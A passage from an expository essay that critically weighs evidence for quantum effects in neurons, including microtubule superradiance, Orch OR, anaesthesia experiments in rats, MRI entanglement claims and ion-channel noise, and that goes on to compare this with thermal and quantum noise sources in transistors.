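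The brain would also need a source of ultraviolet light. A 280-nanometre photon carries about 165 times the thermal energy $kT$ at body temperature, so heat practically never excites a tryptophan. Babcock and colleagues suggest that the light comes from reactions involving oxygen in cells, which do produce very weak light. They also suggest that superradiance might let microtubule bundles carry information quickly, or protect cells by getting rid of harmful ultraviolet energy. The protective role seems easier to defend, because nothing has to receive and interpret a signal.

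In the plant protein UVR8, an ultraviolet sensor, energy transfer between tryptophans does have a known function. According to *A leap in quantum efficiency through light harvesting in photoreceptor UVR8*, tryptophans in the outer parts of the protein pass energy to those at its centre. Out of every 100 photons absorbed, 35 excite the central tryptophans directly and another 38 do so by transfer. The energy then splits the protein in two, which starts a chemical signal. UVR8 gets its photons from sunlight, but nobody has found a comparable source of photons for microtubules in neurons, or a comparable effect of the energy transfer.

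### How long the coherence might last

Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026), in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, simulated how coherence between the eight tryptophans of one tubulin changes over periods from picoseconds to tens of nanoseconds. When the tubulin started in its brightest collective state, most of the coherence disappeared within about a nanosecond. When it started in its darkest state, coherence and entanglement lasted for the whole 80-nanosecond run. When the excitation started out randomly distributed, with no phase relation between the tryptophans, almost no coherence developed.

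They also modelled microtubules with up to 10,400 tryptophans. In a perfectly regular microtubule, the brightest state spread along the whole tube, and the darkest state could last for milliseconds. Random differences in energy, or in the shapes of the tubulins, broke the brightest state into small local patches. The dark states were less affected, but their lifetimes are probably far too long for real tissue, because an excitation in this model can end only by emitting light. The model leaves out the surrounding water, the protein's vibrations and the loss of energy as heat. Babcock and colleagues' figures imply that a tryptophan in water loses energy by these other routes about seven times as fast as it emits light, so a state that avoids emission would still lose its energy.

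Even 80 nanoseconds is over a thousand times shorter than the briefest nerve impulse. Gassab and colleagues suggest that any effect on the cell would most likely be indirect, and they say they don't assume ultraviolet excitations carry out computation in neurons. *What is quantum biology?* gives a similar reason for caution, since experiments suggest that superpositions affect chemical reactions only when the process is extremely fast and the surrounding atoms rearrange very little.

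### Vibrations in microtubules

Hameroff and Penrose place more weight on vibrations. Since 2013, Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has reported that microtubules resonate at frequencies from thousands to trillions of cycles per second. Ma and Wang describe later experiments by the group on living neurons in culture, in which changing these resonances altered the neurons' firing. Few other results deal with neural output. Ma and Wang call the finding important, but say that independent groups still need to establish whether it is reproducible and whether the vibrations meet the quantum conditions of Orch OR.

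Resonance alone doesn't meet those conditions, because classical objects such as wine glasses also resonate. As with tunnelling at the synapse, heat dominates unless the energy of one quantum, $hf$, is at least comparable to $kT$. At 10 megahertz, the frequency Orch OR now uses for its collapses, $kT$ is about 650,000 times larger than $hf$, so the vibration would normally behave classically. The highest reported frequencies, in the trillions of cycles per second, are better candidates for quantum behaviour, but they are much further from the timescale on which neurons fire.

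### The rats that took longer to fall unconscious

Anaesthesia experiments on animals are closer to what Orch OR is about. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues gave eight male rats epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain. In each session, a rat breathed 4% isoflurane, and the researchers timed how long it took to lose the righting reflex. They counted the reflex as lost when the rat, on its back, failed to get to its feet within 30 seconds. They ran 36 sessions before the drug and 76 after it. The people doing the timing didn't know which injections contained the drug.

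After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight rats took longer. When Khan and colleagues left out eight unusual measurements, the interval narrowed to 13 to 43 seconds, which still excludes zero.

The main weakness is that every drug session came after the control sessions. Animals can become tolerant to isoflurane, so the rats might have taken longer to lose consciousness even without the drug. Khan and colleagues estimated from earlier pairs of sessions that tolerance would add about 2.5 seconds a day, or 40 seconds in total, and thought the true figure was probably lower. However, the confidence interval extends to 14.5 seconds a day, which would add 232 seconds in total.

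They also tested four rats that never received epothilone. These rats took 69 seconds longer in late sessions than in early ones, though over a longer period than the drug experiment. After a 41-day break, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the treated rats after the injection. At that rate, tolerance would account for about 45 of the 69 seconds in a typical session ten days after the drug. However, the eight treated rats had been getting slightly faster before their injection, which is some evidence against tolerance. A group given dummy injections throughout, on the same schedule, would help to separate the drug's effect from tolerance.

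Later evidence makes a real effect more likely. Ma and Wang say that a study in mice, using different drugs that act on microtubules, broadly replicated the result. Surgery patients who had received taxanes, a family of microtubule-stabilising cancer drugs, needed more opioid painkillers and had a stronger blood pressure response to the first cut. But they didn't need significantly more anaesthetic, and taxanes can damage nerves outside the brain, which might explain the stronger response to pain. *Conscious active inference II* (2025), by Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat experiment, acknowledges that these drugs generally enter the brain poorly.

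### Classical explanations for the delay

If epothilone does delay anaesthesia, microtubules probably matter to how the anaesthetic works. But the experiment involved no measurement of coherence, and ordinary biology offers several ways for the drug to have this effect:

- Neurons transport receptors and ion channels along microtubules. In the days after an injection, a stabilising drug could change how many of these reach the membrane, making the neurons harder to silence.
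- Anaesthetics can change microtubules chemically. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes an experiment in which the anaesthetic sevoflurane caused mice to add phosphate groups to tau, a protein that stabilises microtubules. The increase appeared within an hour and was gone a day later. Epothilone might counteract the resulting loss of stability.
- A rat that breathes less absorbs the gas more slowly. Epothilone can cause tiredness and weakness, so a treated rat might take longer to lose the reflex even if its brain were just as sensitive to isoflurane.

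A classical model could include all of these. Khan and colleagues write that models based on a quantum state of microtubules predict their result. Orch OR does predict it, but so could a theory in which microtubules affect consciousness only through transport and chemistry.

The fluorescence experiment gives a reason to doubt the quantum version of the explanation. Kalra and colleagues stabilised all their assembled microtubules with paclitaxel, a taxane that binds to tubulin at about the same place as epothilone. Anaesthetics still reduced the energy transfer, so stabilising the microtubules didn't fully protect them from this effect. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the experiment included no unstabilised microtubules to show whether paclitaxel gave partial protection. Repeating the experiment with different stabilising drugs, and testing the same drugs on animals, would connect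 the two results more directly.

### A heartbeat signal in brain scans

Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez made the boldest experimental claim in *Experimental indications of non-classical brain functions* (2022). They borrowed their reasoning from proposals for testing whether gravity is quantum. If two quantum objects become entangled only through a third system, that system can't be entirely classical. In their experiment, the quantum objects were hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water, and the third system was an unknown brain process that might link them.

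The researchers used a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) method that suppresses most of the usual signal and responds to the joint states of several nuclei. In conscious volunteers, they saw bursts of signal in step with the heartbeat across most of the brain. The timing resembled that of heartbeat-evoked potentials, the brain's electrical responses to each heartbeat. The signal depended on the volunteers being awake, and it didn't match any of the usual MRI signals they checked. They concluded that they might have observed entanglement produced by a brain process connected with consciousness.

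But a signal from joint states isn't enough to establish entanglement. In ordinary water, the magnetic fields of many distant nuclei add up and act back on each nucleus, which can produce such signals, and classical equations can describe this effect. The nuclei are also almost completely disordered. In a 3-tesla scanner, the excess of nuclei pointing along the field over those against it is only about one in 100,000, which makes it hard to show that any of them are entangled.

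Heartbeats could also explain the signal, because each beat pushes blood into the brain and slightly moves the tissue, which can change an MRI signal. The link with wakefulness doesn't rule this out, since falling asleep alters heart rate, blood pressure and breathing. A water-filled model that pulsates like a brain would be a useful control. If it produced a similar signal, that would show that no brain process is needed to produce it.

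Ma and Wang say that no independent group has replicated the finding. Even *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying perception and sentience in the neocortex*, which argues that the brain may use quantum computation, says that the observations "require detailed verification". If the entanglement were confirmed, the entangled nuclei in water might still be a by-product of brain activity that has no influence on when a neuron fires.

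### Wiest's case for Orch OR

*A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) combines these results into an argument for Orch OR. Wiest argues that anaesthetics act on microtubules and that microtubules show functionally relevant quantum effects at room temperature. He also argues that the MRI results are direct evidence of a large entangled state in the living brain, and that this state correlates with consciousness and with performance on memory tasks. In his view, each result makes the others more plausible, and Orch OR explains them all.

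Wiest also thinks a quantum theory would solve two philosophical problems. The binding problem is how activity in many neurons can produce one unified experience. Epiphenomenalism is the worry that experience has no effects, because the physical activity of neurons is enough to explain behaviour. He proposes that a unified experience corresponds to the entanglement within a single Orch OR state, and that when this state collapses, it influences what the neurons do.

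The experiments are harder to combine than this suggests, because they concern different things: electrons excited by ultraviolet light in the fluorescence experiments, hydrogen nuclei in water in the MRI experiment, and a drug and a reflex in the rat experiment. Orch OR instead requires a superposition of at least $10^{15}$ tubulins that lasts about $10^{-7}$ seconds and displaces enough mass for gravity to end it. The energy transfer that Kalra and colleagues measured extends across roughly one tubulin. Exciting electrons also moves very little mass, so the excitation would end as light or heat long before the collapse time given by Penrose's formula.

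Entanglement doesn't solve the binding problem on its own either. It can't carry messages, so it couldn't send what the brain's visual areas detect in a face to the areas that process a voice. Ions in a neuron also constantly become entangled with the water around them, and nobody thinks this unites them in one experience. Wiest can reply that only a state that collapses as a whole counts, but then his solution depends on Orch OR being right about collapse, which none of these experiments tested.

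Sceptics also doubt that microtubules are the right place to look. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* cites Bernard Baars and David Edelman's objection that large-scale activity between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, is what reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious states. Microtubules are present in both states. A change inside the microtubules could still accompany the large-scale one, as Orch OR predicts. To find it, researchers would have to measure coherence in the brain microtubules of an animal as it loses and regains consciousness, and then show that altering the coherence without altering the chemistry changes how the neurons fire.

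## Noise in neurons and whether it is quantum in origin

Quantum randomness requires much less of the brain than a coherent microtubule does, because it doesn't need lasting coherence. Neurons do look random. When an experimenter repeats a stimulus, a neuron's impulses arrive at slightly different times, often a millisecond or so apart, and some don't arrive at all. It is harder to say whether any of this randomness is quantum, and whether that would matter.

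### The random opening of ion channels

Heat constantly jostles the protein that forms an ion channel, and sometimes tips it from closed to open or back. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* (O'Donnell and van Rossum, 2014) puts the time for each switch at under a microsecond. The membrane voltage sets the odds of a switch but not when it happens.

Suppose that a membrane has $N$ identical channels, each open with probability $p$, and that an open channel carries a current $i$. A single channel's current then has a mean of $ip$ and a variance of $i^2p(1-p)$. If the channels open independently, the means add up and so do the variances. The relative fluctuation of the total current is its standard deviation divided by its mean:

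$$\frac{\sqrt{N i^2\,p(1-p)}}{N i p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

With $p=0.5$, the current through 100 channels fluctuates by 10%, and through 10,000 channels by 1%.

Having many channels also reduces noise less than the second figure suggests, because the sodium channels that start an impulse are nearly all closed until it begins. If only 1% of 10,000 channels are open on average, their total current fluctuates by 10%, as much as that of 100 channels that are each open half the time.

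The resulting voltage changes are usually small. O'Donnell and van Rossum cite recordings from cultured rat neurons in which the voltage fluctuated by less than 0.3 millivolts, mostly because of potassium channels. They cite similar results from slices of rat cortex. A typical neuron has to rise by 10 millivolts or more from rest before it fires, so channel noise alone rarely makes a large cell fire. In their simulations, it almost never made a patch of membrane larger than about 400 square micrometres fire. Smaller patches did fire, and potassium channels caused more of these impulses than sodium channels. Potassium channels let positive charge out of the cell, so when too many of them happen to close at once, the voltage rises.

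Small fluctuations can still affect how a cell behaves. O'Donnell and van Rossum describe an experiment by Alan Dorval and John White on cells near the hippocampus whose voltage slowly oscillates. A computer calculated the current that a set of sodium channels would carry and injected it into the cell. The normal oscillations appeared when the simulated channels opened at random, but not when they followed their average behaviour. The oscillations therefore depended on noise, but random numbers from a computer were enough to produce them. This comes close to directly applying the substitution test for quantum effects, at least for one type of channel in one type of cell.

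### Synapses that often fail

Synapses are noisier than membranes. Many synapses in the cortex release either one vesicle of transmitter or none when an impulse arrives. The channel formula also applies to them, with $N=1$. If the probability of release is 0.3, the relative fluctuation is $\sqrt{0.7/0.3}$, or about 150%.

The response varies even when release succeeds. A vesicle holds roughly 2,000 transmitter molecules, but the number differs between vesicles, and the molecules drift at random across the gap. The response also depends on how close to the receptors the vesicle opens. The molecules then have to bind to receptors, many of which are ion channels that open and close at random. The impulse can also vary slightly in shape each time. According to *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, that shape is fundamental to how strongly and reliably the synapse transmits.

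*A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks synaptic noise first and channel noise second in a large type of cortical neuron. "Synaptic noise" there means the unpredictable arrival of impulses from other cells. Some of those impulses may carry signals that an experimenter doesn't know how to read, so some of this noise may not be random. Channel noise isn't negligible, though. In *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, it accounted for about half of the timing precision that neurons lost when the researchers added background noise.

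### How thin an axon can be

Noise has the greatest effect in the thinnest axons, where few channels carry each impulse. Recording from inside such axons is very difficult, so Faisal and Laughlin simulated them channel by channel in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (2007). Below a diameter of 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres, random channel openings set off so many false impulses that the axon could no longer communicate.

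Axons between 0.1 and 0.5 micrometres wide transmitted impulses, but their timing was poor. An impulse advances because current from the few sodium channels that have already opened flows ahead of it along the axon. When slightly more channels open than usual, the impulse speeds up. Occasionally some channels further along are already open by chance, and the impulse jumps several hundred micrometres ahead. In an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, the spread in arrival times grew from 0.38 milliseconds at the start to about 0.6 milliseconds after 2 millimetres. The information that each impulse could carry fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6. Fewer than 1% of impulses failed to arrive, and axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

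The physicist Tim Palmer says in *Human Creativity and Consciousness* (2020) that thermal noise can corrupt impulses in axons about 0.5 micrometres wide, five times the 0.1-micrometre limit often quoted from Faisal's work. The two figures are compatible, because timing errors become noticeable below about 0.5 micrometres, while communication breaks down near 0.1.

Palmer also points out that 0.5 micrometres is about the median width of axons in human white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring. This doesn't show that half of these axons are noisy, because most of them have a myelin sheath and Faisal and Laughlin simulated bare axons. They cite measurements of only about 0.01 milliseconds of jitter in myelinated axons from cats and frogs, although those axons were several micrometres wide. The local branches that connect neighbouring cells in the cortex are a better example of noisy axons,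 since they average 0.3 micrometres wide and have no myelin.

### How one event can become many

A single channel can affect a whole neuron if the neuron is already close to its threshold. An open sodium channel has a resistance $R_c$ of about 50 billion ohms, and about 115 millivolts drive sodium into a resting cell. If the cell's own resistance is $R$, one channel that stays open long enough raises the voltage by

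$$\Delta V=115\text{ millivolts}\times\frac{R}{R+R_c}$$

One open ion channel raises the voltage of a cell with a resistance of 100 million ohms by about 0.2 millivolts, which matters only if the cell was about to fire anyway. A very thin axon might have a resistance of 10 billion ohms, so the same channel could raise its voltage by 19 millivolts, enough to start an impulse from rest.

An extra impulse in one neuron causes more in others. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise*, recorded from the part of the cortex that handles whisker touch in living rats and found that one extra impulse in a neuron led to about 28 additional impulses in the neurons it connects to. If it connects to about a thousand neurons, each has only about a 3% chance of firing an extra impulse, but at least one of them almost certainly will.

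If each of those 28 impulses produced 28 more, there would be over 20,000 after three steps, and the cortex would have a seizure. Inhibitory neurons must therefore hold down the total. But they can't restore the original timing of every impulse, so the detailed pattern of firing soon differs from what it would have been without the extra impulse. London and colleagues took this as evidence that the cortex relies mainly on how often neurons fire, because the exact timing of impulses is too noisy.

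This experiment supports one part of the case for quantum randomness, that a single impulse can change the network. It doesn't show that a quantum event produced the first impulse.

### Seeing a single photon

Vision is a much clearer case of a quantum event affecting behaviour. Rods, the light-sensitive cells used for night vision, can each respond to one photon. In 1942, Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people could see flashes when their rods absorbed only about 5 to 14 photons. The flashes fell on roughly 500 rods, so few rods could have absorbed more than one photon.

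A rod amplifies the effect of a single photon. The photon changes the shape of one pigment molecule, which activates a series of enzymes, and these close hundreds of ion channels. Standard quantum mechanics gives only a probability that a particular rod will absorb a particular photon, so quantum randomness helps determine whether a person reports a very faint flash.

In 2016, Jonathan Tinsley, Alipasha Vaziri and colleagues tested whether people can detect a single photon. Volunteers sat in the dark and judged which of two moments had contained a photon. They were right 51.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and 60% of the time when they felt confident. Most photons that enter the eye never reach a rod, so a large effect was impossible. The result is suggestive, but the older experiment is enough to show that single quantum events contribute to what people see.

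Heat can also change the shape of the pigment without any light. This happens roughly once every two or three minutes in a monkey's rod, and the rod responds just as it would to a photon. The rest of the brain cannot distinguish the two events, so even in this unusually clear case, the quantum origin of the event makes no difference to what neurons do with it.

### Reliable neurons and averaging

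Other experiments show little noise. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* notes that single cortical neurons in a dish can fire very reliably when an experimenter stimulates them directly. It concludes that most of the variation in how neurons fire in living animals comes from the activity of the surrounding network. That activity may look random only because nobody has measured all its signals.

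*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) tested this by tracking the whiskers of mice as they touched objects. More than 70% of the impulses came in brief periods just after a touch. The number of impulses per touch varied less than it would if impulses occurred independently at random, and often varied as little as possible. For example, if a neuron fires 1.3 impulses per touch on average, the variance is smallest when it fires once on 70% of touches and twice on 30%, because it can't fire a fraction of an impulse. The variance is then 0.21, whereas independent random impulses would give 1.3.

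These neurons are in the same region of cortex that London and colleagues studied in rats, but the two results are compatible. A touch sends a strong, well-timed signal to many cells at once, which can override small disturbances that would otherwise spread through the network. A computer model of rat cortex in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* shows both effects. Random transmitter release makes two runs diverge quickly, yet input from the thalamus still produces impulses at reliable times.

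Averaging over many neurons also reduces noise. If 100 neurons carry the same signal and each has independent noise of 50%, their average has noise of only 5%. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* relies on this when it treats noise in firing rates as negligible. But neurons that share inputs also share some of their noise, and averaging can't remove the shared part. If every pair of the 100 neurons has a noise correlation of 0.1, the average still has noise of about 16%, and adding more neurons barely reduces it.

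A single random channel opening usually has no lasting effect on what an animal does. It is most likely to matter when the brain is nearly balanced between two responses or when a signal is very weak.

### Stapp's argument from calcium ions

The physicist Henry Stapp wanted more from amplification than unpredictability. Since the 1990s he has argued that quantum uncertainty at synapses gives conscious choice something to act on. His argument runs roughly like this:

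1. Calcium ions trigger the release of transmitter, and they enter the synapse through channels about a nanometre wide or less. By the uncertainty principle, an ion confined so narrowly has an uncertain sideways speed.
2. As the ion travels towards a vesicle, its wave spreads until it is much larger than the site where the ion has to bind.
3. The synapse is therefore in a superposition of releasing transmitter and not releasing it.
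4. The same happens at a huge number of synapses, and neurons amplify the differences. The whole brain comes to be in a superposition of different patterns of activity.
5. A conscious choice influences which pattern becomes actual.

Mitra, Roy and Hastings (2007), in *Co-operativity in neurons and the role of noise in brain*, claim, much like the fourth premise, that uncertainty in ions will spread the brain's state over many "virtual macroscopic states". However, they also expect quantum effects to average out over large numbers of channels.

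The first premise is standard physics. For a calcium ion confined to a nanometre, the uncertainty in speed is at least

$$\Delta v=\frac{\hbar}{2m\,\Delta x}\approx0.8\text{ metres per second}$$

In empty space, the ion's wave would spread by 0.8 micrometres in a microsecond, much further than the distance to a nearby vesicle.

However, the second premise fails as stated because a synapse is full of water. Collisions with water destroy the ion's coherence within about $10^{-13}$ seconds, so its wave has no time to spread freely. Heat also gives the ion a random speed of about 250 metres per second in any one direction, some 300 times the quantum minimum. Ordinary diffusion carries a calcium ion about 30 to 40 nanometres in a microsecond, so no one could predict whether it would reach the vesicle even if Planck's constant were zero.

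A weaker version of the third and fourth premises still holds. Neurotransmitter release is uncertain, and networks of neurons can amplify the uncertainty into different patterns of activity. But decoherence makes these patterns behave like classical alternatives. Stapp accepts this but correctly replies, as Penrose does, that decoherence doesn't determine which one occurs.

The argument therefore depends on the fifth premise. If the mind simply favoured one outcome, as in Beck and Eccles's proposal about tunnelling electrons, it would violate standard quantum mechanics. Stapp tries to avoid this violation with the quantum Zeno effect, in which repeated measurements keep a system in the same state. On his account, the mind chooses only how often to repeat a measurement of the brain, and the outcomes still follow the usual probabilities.

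The Zeno effect works because a coherent system leaves its starting state very slowly at first. The probability that it has left after a short time $t$ is proportional to $t^2$. Suppose that someone measures it $n$ times during a period $T$. The total probability of leaving is then proportional to

$$n\left(\frac{T}{n}\right)^2=\frac{T^2}{n}$$

which shrinks as $n$ grows. Once the surroundings have destroyed the coherence, the probability of leaving normally grows in proportion to $t$ instead. The total becomes $n\times T/n=T$, and extra measurements change nothing. Stapp maintains that his mechanism survives decoherence. But water molecules already "measure" an ion trillions of times a second, so a mind that acted on the timescale of thought would have to find some much better protected quantity to measure, and Stapp hasn't identified one.

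### Whether ordinary heat is quantum

The noise in channels and synapses comes from heat, which physicists usually describe as the disorderly motion of molecules. In *Neuronal noise as a physical resource for human cognition*, Palmer and O'Shea (2014) call channel noise thermal but trace its ultimate origin to quantum decoherence among molecules. Decoherence can be only part of the explanation, because it needs an existing superposition to act on.

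Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, describe how heat could keep producing such superpositions. They treat molecules as hard balls and ask how accurately one ball can be aimed at another. If a ball's position is uncertain by $a$, its sideways speed is uncertain by at least $\hbar/2ma$, and the ball drifts off course as it travels the distance $l$ to the next collision. For two balls of mass $m$ and average speed $v$, the total uncertainty in aim is

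$$\Delta b=\sqrt2\left(a+\frac{\hbar\,l}{2a\,m\,v}\right)$$

A smaller $a$ makes the first term smaller but the second one larger, so there is a minimum that no amount of care can reduce. Each collision then magnifies the uncertainty, because a ball that strikes slightly off-centre leaves at a noticeably different angle. For balls of radius $r$, the factor is $1+2l/r$. After $n_Q$ collisions the uncertainty is as large as a ball, and quantum physics no longer determines which ball gets hit next:

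$$n_Q=\frac{\log(r/\Delta b)}{\log(1+2l/r)}$$

Albrecht and Phillips worked this out for four systems:

| System | Radius | Smallest uncertainty in aim | Collisions needed, $n_Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.16 nanometres | 2.9 nanometres | −0.3 |
| Water at body temperature | 0.30 nanometres | 0.13 nanometres | 0.6 |
| Billiard balls | 2.9 centimetres | $5\times10^{-17}$ metres | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 1 metre | $3\times10^{-18}$ metres | 25 |

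A value below 1 means that quantum uncertainty dominates almost immediately. The exact figure means little, because water molecules don't fly freely between collisions. But even if quantum uncertainty took 100 collisions to dominate, that would be only about ten trillionths of a second. I think this is a good argument that the detailed motion of water in a cell is unpredictable for quantum reasons, and water helps to determine when a channel opens.

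Albrecht and Phillips go further and claim that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. Their main example is a coin toss. They assume that channel noise makes the timing of nerve signals to the hand uncertain by a millisecond, and calculate that this changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to make the result random. The calculation assumes a coin a centimetre wide that leaves the hand at 10 metres per second, spins over 600 times a second and would rise about 5 metres. At a more realistic 40 turns per second, the same timing error changes the rotation by only about 0.03 of a turn. Noise in the nerves also affects how hard and at what angle the thumb strikes the coin, so a fuller calculation might support their conclusion, but this one doesn't establish it.

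Albrecht and Phillips say that a single example of useful chance with no quantum source would refute their claim. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested betting on the millionth digit of π, which is fixed by mathematics. They reply that the chance lies in how someone chooses which digit to bet on, and that neurons or roulette wheels make that choice random. This reply saves their claim but also shows how hard it is to test, because some physical process always has to make the choice.

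The more important objection for neurons is that the noise would have the same statistics whether its origin was quantum or classical. Planck's constant appears in the formula for how soon the paths of molecules become unpredictable, but not in the formula for how much the current through $N$ channels fluctuates, which depends only on how many channels there are and how often they open. Classical molecules with slightly uncertain starting positions would also become unpredictable after a few collisions, and would open the channels just as randomly. Showing that quantum uncertainty is large enough to cause the noise therefore doesn't show that a neuron would behave differently if its molecules were classical.

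Albrecht and Phillips could answer that the unknown starting positions were the result of earlier quantum events. They may be right, although they accept that their argument doesn't work under every interpretation of quantum mechanics. In Bohmian mechanics, for example, the randomness would still reflect ignorance of where the molecules are.

If Albrecht and Phillips are right, the randomness in neurons is quantum in origin, but so is the randomness in air and billiard balls. An experimenter couldn't tell from a recording of one channel whether its noise was quantum or classical. They would have to find correlations between separate channels that exceeded Bell's limit, in conditions where no ordinary signal could pass between the channels. No known feature of channel noise suggests that such correlations exist.

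## Noise in transistors and how digital circuits suppress it

Most transistor noise comes from heat, like channel noise in neurons. Yet a processor with billions of transistors, many switching billions of times a second, gives the same answer to the same calculation day after day. Designers achieve this with voltages much larger than the noise and circuits that remove small errors before they add up.

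### Where the noise comes from

Chips have five main physical sources of noise and error. The table labels a source thermal if heat drives it, and quantum if it depends on tunnelling or on a nuclear event that is random according to quantum mechanics.

| Source | What happens | Thermal or quantum? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal noise | Heat moves charges about in a conductor | Thermal, at frequencies well below 6 terahertz |
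| Shot noise | Electrons cross a barrier one at a time | Thermal if heat carries them over it, quantum if they tunnel |
| Random telegraph noise | A defect captures and releases an electron | Both |
| Tunnelling leakage | Electrons tunnel through a thin insulator | Quantum |
| Radiation | A fast particle releases charge in the silicon | Quantum |

Thermal noise occurs in every resistor, even with no battery attached. The electrons' random motion produces a small fluctuating voltage, which John Johnson measured at Bell Labs in the 1920s and his colleague Harry Nyquist explained. The spectral density, which is the squared noise voltage per hertz of bandwidth, is

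$$S_V=4kTR$$

where $R$ is the resistance. At room temperature, a resistance of 10,000 ohms produces about 0.4 millivolts of noise over a bandwidth of a gigahertz.

Shot noise arises because charge comes in whole electrons. If the electrons cross a barrier independently and $N$ cross on average in a given time, the actual number typically varies by about $\sqrt N$. A current of a billionth of an ampere carries only about six electrons per nanosecond, so it fluctuates by 40% from one nanosecond to the next. A current a thousand times larger fluctuates by about 1.3%. The spectral density of the current is

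$$S_I=2qI$$

where $q$ is the electron's charge and $I$ the average current.

In a transistor below its threshold voltage, shot noise and thermal noise are the same thing (*Large deviations theory for noisy non-linear electronics*, 2022). With no voltage between source and drain, heat still carries electrons over the barrier in both directions, as two equal and opposite currents of size $I_0$. These currents cancel on average, but their shot noise adds up to $4qI_0$. A small voltage $V$ multiplies one of the currents by $e^{-qV/kT}$, so the transistor conducts like a resistor with $1/R=qI_0/kT$. Substituting this into $4qI_0$ gives $4kT/R$, the formula for thermal current noise.

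Random telegraph noise comes from defects in or beside the insulating layer under the transistor's gate. The current through the transistor drops when a defect captures an electron and recovers when the defect releases it. The current therefore jumps between two levels, much like the current through a single ion channel.

Engineers usually attribute these jumps to electrons tunnelling between the transistor's channel and a defect in the insulator. *Spatially resolved random telegraph fluctuations of a single trap* (2024) describes problems with this explanation. For example, such defects seem too far from the channel to disturb the current much. The single defect in that experiment lay at the boundary between the silicon and the insulator. It switched slowly, over milliseconds to seconds, between an inactive state and one in which it captured and released electrons very quickly.

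Temperature also affects which defects contribute noise. According to *Investigation of Low Frequency Noise in CryoCMOS devices* (2025), a defect contributes only if its energy is within a few $kT$ of the Fermi level, roughly the energy up to which electrons fill the available states. In very cold chips, defects capture electrons mainly through nuclear tunnelling, in which the atoms around the defect tunnel into a new arrangement.

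*Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits* (Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each source of noise contributes in circuits made with a modern manufacturing process. In these low-voltage circuits, thermal fluctuations made up about 70% of the signal's power, and most of the rest came from slow changes that engineers usually attribute to defects. The researchers work for Extropic, which wants to compute with this noise, but the split is plausible for circuits of this type. It depends on the range of frequencies measured, since low-frequency measurements pick up more of the noise from defects.

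Tunnelling leakage is mostly a steady current, so it wastes power more than it corrupts data. It grows roughly tenfold for every 0.2 nanometres that a silicon dioxide layer is thinned. Manufacturers reduced it by switching to hafnium oxide, because a thicker layer of that material controls the transistor equally well. Electrons can also tunnel directly from source to drain if the two are only a few nanometres apart.

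Radiation produces much larger disturbances. Cosmic rays create fast neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits a silicon nucleus sends charged fragments through the chip. A fragment that deposits a million electronvolts frees about 280,000 electrons, while a small wire charged to 0.8 volts may hold only about 500 extra charges. Most of the freed charge goes elsewhere, but a small part can be enough to flip a bit.

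### The frequency at which thermal noise becomes quantum

The formula $4kTR$ can't be right at all frequencies. It gives the same noise in every hertz of bandwidth, so the total over an unlimited range would be infinite. *Classical noise, Quantum noise and Secure communication* (2015) compares this to the ultraviolet catastrophe, the infinite amount of light that classical physics predicted for hot objects. Max Planck's solution to that problem also works for resistors:

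$$S_V=4R\,\frac{hf}{e^{hf/kT}-1}$$

When $hf$ is much smaller than $kT$, the denominator is approximately $hf/kT$, so Planck's constant $h$ cancels, leaving $4kTR$. The noise begins to fall steeply near the frequency $kT/h$, so the total is finite. *Statistical Physics* (2013) gives this total as about 4 millivolts for a 100-ohm resistor at room temperature.

At room temperature, $kT/h$ is about 6,000 gigahertz. For a processor running at 5 gigahertz, the quantum formula gives 0.04% less noise than the classical one. The sharpest voltage changes in a chip last a few picoseconds and involve frequencies of around 100 gigahertz, but the difference there is still less than 1%. At a kilohertz, the timescale of a nerve impulse, the difference is less than one part in ten billion. Superconducting quantum computers also use frequencies of about 5 gigahertz, but they operate within about a hundredth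 of a degree of absolute zero, where $kT/h$ is only 0.2 gigahertz.

Many physicists add a further term, $2hfR$, for the zero-point energy that remains at absolute zero. Kish, Niklasson and Granqvist (2015), in *Zero-point term and quantum effects in the Johnson noise of resistors*, dispute this. They argue that if the term were always present, someone could build a perpetual motion machine by switching a capacitor between two resistors. They assume that working the switches takes negligible energy, which is doubtful when the other energies are so small. An experiment with superconducting junctions also did find the extra term. The dispute hardly matters for ordinary chips, because at 5 gigahertz the term would add 0.04% to the noise, almost exactly cancelling the reduction in Planck's formula.

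### How large the noise is compared with the signal

A wire in a chip, together with the transistor gates connected to it, stores charge like a capacitor. Heat gives the capacitor an average energy of $kT/2$. Since the energy of a capacitor is $CV^2/2$, the typical size of the voltage noise is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{kT}{C}}$$

The resistance doesn't appear because a larger one produces more noise per hertz but makes the voltage change more slowly, and the two effects cancel. For a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads ($10^{-16}$ farads) at 300 kelvin, $\sigma$ is about 6.4 millivolts. Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues give a capacitance of 0.3 femtofarads or more for circuits made with the latest manufacturing processes, which reduces $\sigma$ to 3.7 millivolts or less.

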